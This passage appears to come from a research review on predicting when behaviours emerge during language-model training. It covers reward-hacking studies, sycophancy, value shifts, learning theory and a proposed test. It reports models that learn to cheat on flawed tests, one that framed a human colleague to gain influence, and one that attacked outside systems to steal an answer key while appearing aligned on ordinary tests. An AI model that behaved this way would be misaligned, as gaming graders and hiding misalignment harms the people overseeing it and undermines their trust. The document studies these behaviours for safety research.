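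*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and only 24 training steps. Misalignment rose as the model started to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. The onset of cheating is therefore a useful warning sign, but it comes too late to be a forecast.

They also tried to prevent the misalignment. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. It then learned to cheat sooner, after 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run. It also became more misaligned, with runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

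The earlier start fits the small example of learning from reward, if the documents made the model more likely to try cheating. The increase in misalignment is a warning about how to measure the starting state, because anyone who had relied on what the model said about cheating would have predicted less misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said without breaking the link it had already learned between cheating and bad behaviour, and may even have strengthened that link.

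The results also vary between models. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models of four sizes. When the models' only information about the cheats came from invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. Cheating appeared in this setting only after the researchers increased the randomness of the models' exploration.

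Misalignment was less consistent than cheating. In a test where the model could frame a human colleague to gain influence, one run of the smaller Olmo model did so 65% of the time and another did so 39% of the time. In a different setting, a model learned to cheat and then stopped. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another experiment in which models cheated without becoming severely misaligned.

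Anthropic later ran a larger version, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests afterwards, it attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, which the model from before this training never did. This shows that the disposition appeared during the run, but not at which step. The model also seemed aligned in tests without a clear grader, so a forecast of its results on ordinary alignment tests would have missed the change.

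### When values and habits shift

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the values that models expressed during post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards a position.

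The changes came early in supervised fine-tuning. Training the smallest Llama model on real conversations with an earlier chatbot raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and this probability was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on a different dataset hardly raised the probability of a neutral answer, but it raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. The direction of the change made sense because the chatbot in the first dataset tended to give neutral answers, but the timing was only observed, not predicted.

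The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favour one response over another, and it changed values much less, mostly by 0.2 or less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. When they built a dataset whose paired responses clearly differed in values, preference optimization could shift the model's values too. This is qualitatively what the linear theory would suggest, because a distinction almost absent from the data has almost no strength.

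A larger study shows that a single rule about training stages will not work, because sycophancy appears at different stages in different models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* measured how much more often a model abandons its answer after a user disagrees than after a neutral remark, using 741 snapshots from 30 models. In OLMo-3 7B, the difference jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when developers added instruction data to the later part of pretraining. K2-Horizon showed the tendency from the first available snapshot. In Apertus 8B, the difference stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27.

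The timing depended on each model's data and training recipe, but no one had calculated it. A rule that models start giving in when they first see instructions would have been wrong for Apertus, because its pretraining data already contained some instructions.

Other habits change at different stages or not at all. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often OLMo-2 7B overlooked a user's goal when giving advice. For requests that combined a practical constraint with distress, the rate was 52% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 14% after preference optimization. For another type of request, most of the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a measure of social bias in a smaller OLMo 2 model stayed between 0.59 and 0.60 throughout post-training.

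### Predictions that stop short of a date

Researchers have made some predictions about dispositions before training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how training a model to follow one value changes how it follows others. The researchers trained models separately on each of 49 values and tested them on 66. Similarities between the values in the model's internal activity before training predicted the side effects with a correlation of 0.45, compared with only 0.05 for similarities between written descriptions of the values. The method predicts which values will shift, but not when they will shift.

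Different language models learn skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of models from four families, with up to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. Between pairs of models, these orders had an average correlation of 0.81, even though the models had different training data. The agreement disappeared when they instead recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

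They also predicted the learning curves of tasks that combine several skills, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. They compared the model's internal activity on a new task with its activity on other tasks, then used those tasks' learning curves to predict the new one. On average, the predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the method required a model that could already do the task and learning curves from the same training run, so it could fill in missing curves but not forecast a run that had not started. It is unknown whether dispositions have an equally stable order, and the results on giving in to users suggest that they may not.

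### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, could give AI safety work firmer foundations. One reason they give is that governments will probably need to regulate AI in some form, which is difficult if no one can clearly describe the technology. A theory that identified the variables that matter would help.

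A theory of training could also help mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the internal mechanisms of trained networks. Researchers in that field often assume that concepts correspond to directions and that a few components carry out each function. A theory could establish when these assumptions hold and explain why a mechanism formed. The results on concept directions by Yang and colleagues are an example.

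They also respond to the objection that language models are too complex by arguing that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole. For example, theory already helps developers transfer settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones. They answer the objection that only high-level behaviour matters by comparing their approach to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three levels to be necessary. They also argue that people will still need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems, even if those systems eventually do most of this research.

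Critics see little practical benefit in the theory so far. Much of it explains effects that researchers already knew about, and simpler arguments can produce some of its most useful results, including the rules for transferring settings. Critics also point out that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it cannot replace an audit of that network. Others think the field still needs a theory of data, because the abilities of language models depend heavily on the structure of text.

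The lack of a theory of data seems the most serious of these problems for forecasting dispositions, because mode strength is a property of the data and is the input researchers least know how to measure. Simon and colleagues agree that both theories are needed and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Their analogy to physics also suggests limits, since physics constrains what an animal can do but no one uses it to predict when a child will first tell a lie.

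### Detecting stages with the local learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that looks for stages in training and tries to link them to changes inside the network. It draws on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low.

Suppose a network has reached weights $w^*$ at a minimum of the loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume falls approximately as

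$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (It is unrelated to the earlier uses of this letter.) With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the range of acceptable weights is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. With a flatter loss of $w^4$, $\lambda$ is ¼. Making $\varepsilon$ 10,000 times smaller then shrinks the range 100-fold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. A lower value means that more of the weights can change without harm, which makes the solution simpler in this sense.

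Researchers cannot measure this volume directly in a large network. Instead, they add noise to the weights while holding them near $w^*$, and record how much the loss rises on average. With $n$ training examples and an average loss of $L_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(w)\right]-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues applied this method to a small transformer with two attention layers, trained to predict text. They used the curve of the coefficient to divide training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then learned longer common sequences, and then formed the parts needed for induction. They also found stages in a transformer that learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Some of these changes were hard to see in the loss alone.

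The coefficient can detect a stage but not forecast it, because it describes weights that the network has already reached. A change in the coefficient also does not show what the network has learned, so Hoogland and colleagues had to match the stages to behaviour with separate tests. The mathematics assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is usually not true in the middle of training.

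Singular learning theory has a formula for estimating when a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible weights by how well they explain the data, will switch from one solution to another. The free energy of a region of weights is approximately $nL+\lambda\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the region's loss and $\lambda$ is its learning coefficient. The region with the lowest free energy dominates. If a new solution has a loss that is 0.01 lower but a coefficient that is 10 higher, it takes over after about 9,100 examples. Predicting this switch in advance requires the loss and coefficient of a solution that the network has not found yet. The formula also counts examples seen by an ideal learner, which do not translate directly into steps of gradient descent.

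Detection could still provide a short warning if internal changes come before changes in behaviour. In the exact solution, two measurements of a weak mode during a plateau are enough to calculate its growth rate and when it will reach half strength. If a disposition grew this way, researchers could forecast it partway through training without estimating its strength from the data, but they would need to know already what to measure.

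### A test that could fail

Researchers could test the theory by training small language models on datasets of simple artificial conversations. In each conversation, the user states one of two opinions and the assistant replies with one of the same two. The user and the assistant each express the two opinions equally often. The datasets differ only in how often the assistant agrees with the user.

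If we code the opinions as +1 and −1, the mode strength is the share of replies that agree minus the share that disagree. With a starting strength of 0.001, the half-learning times are:

| Replies that agree | Mode strength | Gradient descent | Simplified Muon (different time units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 4.18τ | 0.63 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 6.21τ | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 13.2τ | 0.32 |

The natural baseline is word frequency, since models generally learn frequent words and facts sooner. Every word occurs equally often in all three datasets, so this baseline predicts that the disposition will appear at the same time in each. A tougher baseline counts how often an opinion occurs with a matching reply, similar to the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found. If learning requires a fixed number of such pairs, it should take 1.5 times as long with 60% agreement as with 90%. The linear theory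 predicts 3.2 times as long. Nearly lazy training would again give equal half-times.

The researchers would set the time scale using only the dataset with 75% agreement, much as Rawal and DeWeese fixed one constant before predicting the rest. If the model half-learns that dataset at step 1,000, the other two datasets should be half-learned at about steps 670 and 2,130. The researchers would publish these predictions, the test questions and the allowed error before starting the remaining runs. They would also have to measure the starting strength, which could differ between models.

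Each condition would need several optimizers and at least five seeds, since the experiments on insecure code showed large differences between just two seeds. The theory predicts the opposite order for the simplified Muon, and that prediction is unlikely to be correct by chance. There is no formula for Adam, so the Adam runs would show how well the gradient-descent forecast applies to an optimizer that developers actually use.

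The theory would fail this test if the dates fell outside the published range, if counting pairs predicted them better, or if the differences between seeds were as large as those between datasets. It could easily fail, because language models use cross-entropy rather than squared error and contain nonlinear functions that the formula ignores. If it passed, the next step would be to test it on a disposition in ordinary text, where researchers would have to estimate the strength instead of choosing it.

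For reinforcement learning, a forecast would need to give a range of likely onset times instead of a single one. Researchers could measure how often a model cheats before training, publish a range that should contain the onset in 80% of runs, and then train 20 copies with different seeds. The forecast would have failed if most of the copies started cheating outside that range.
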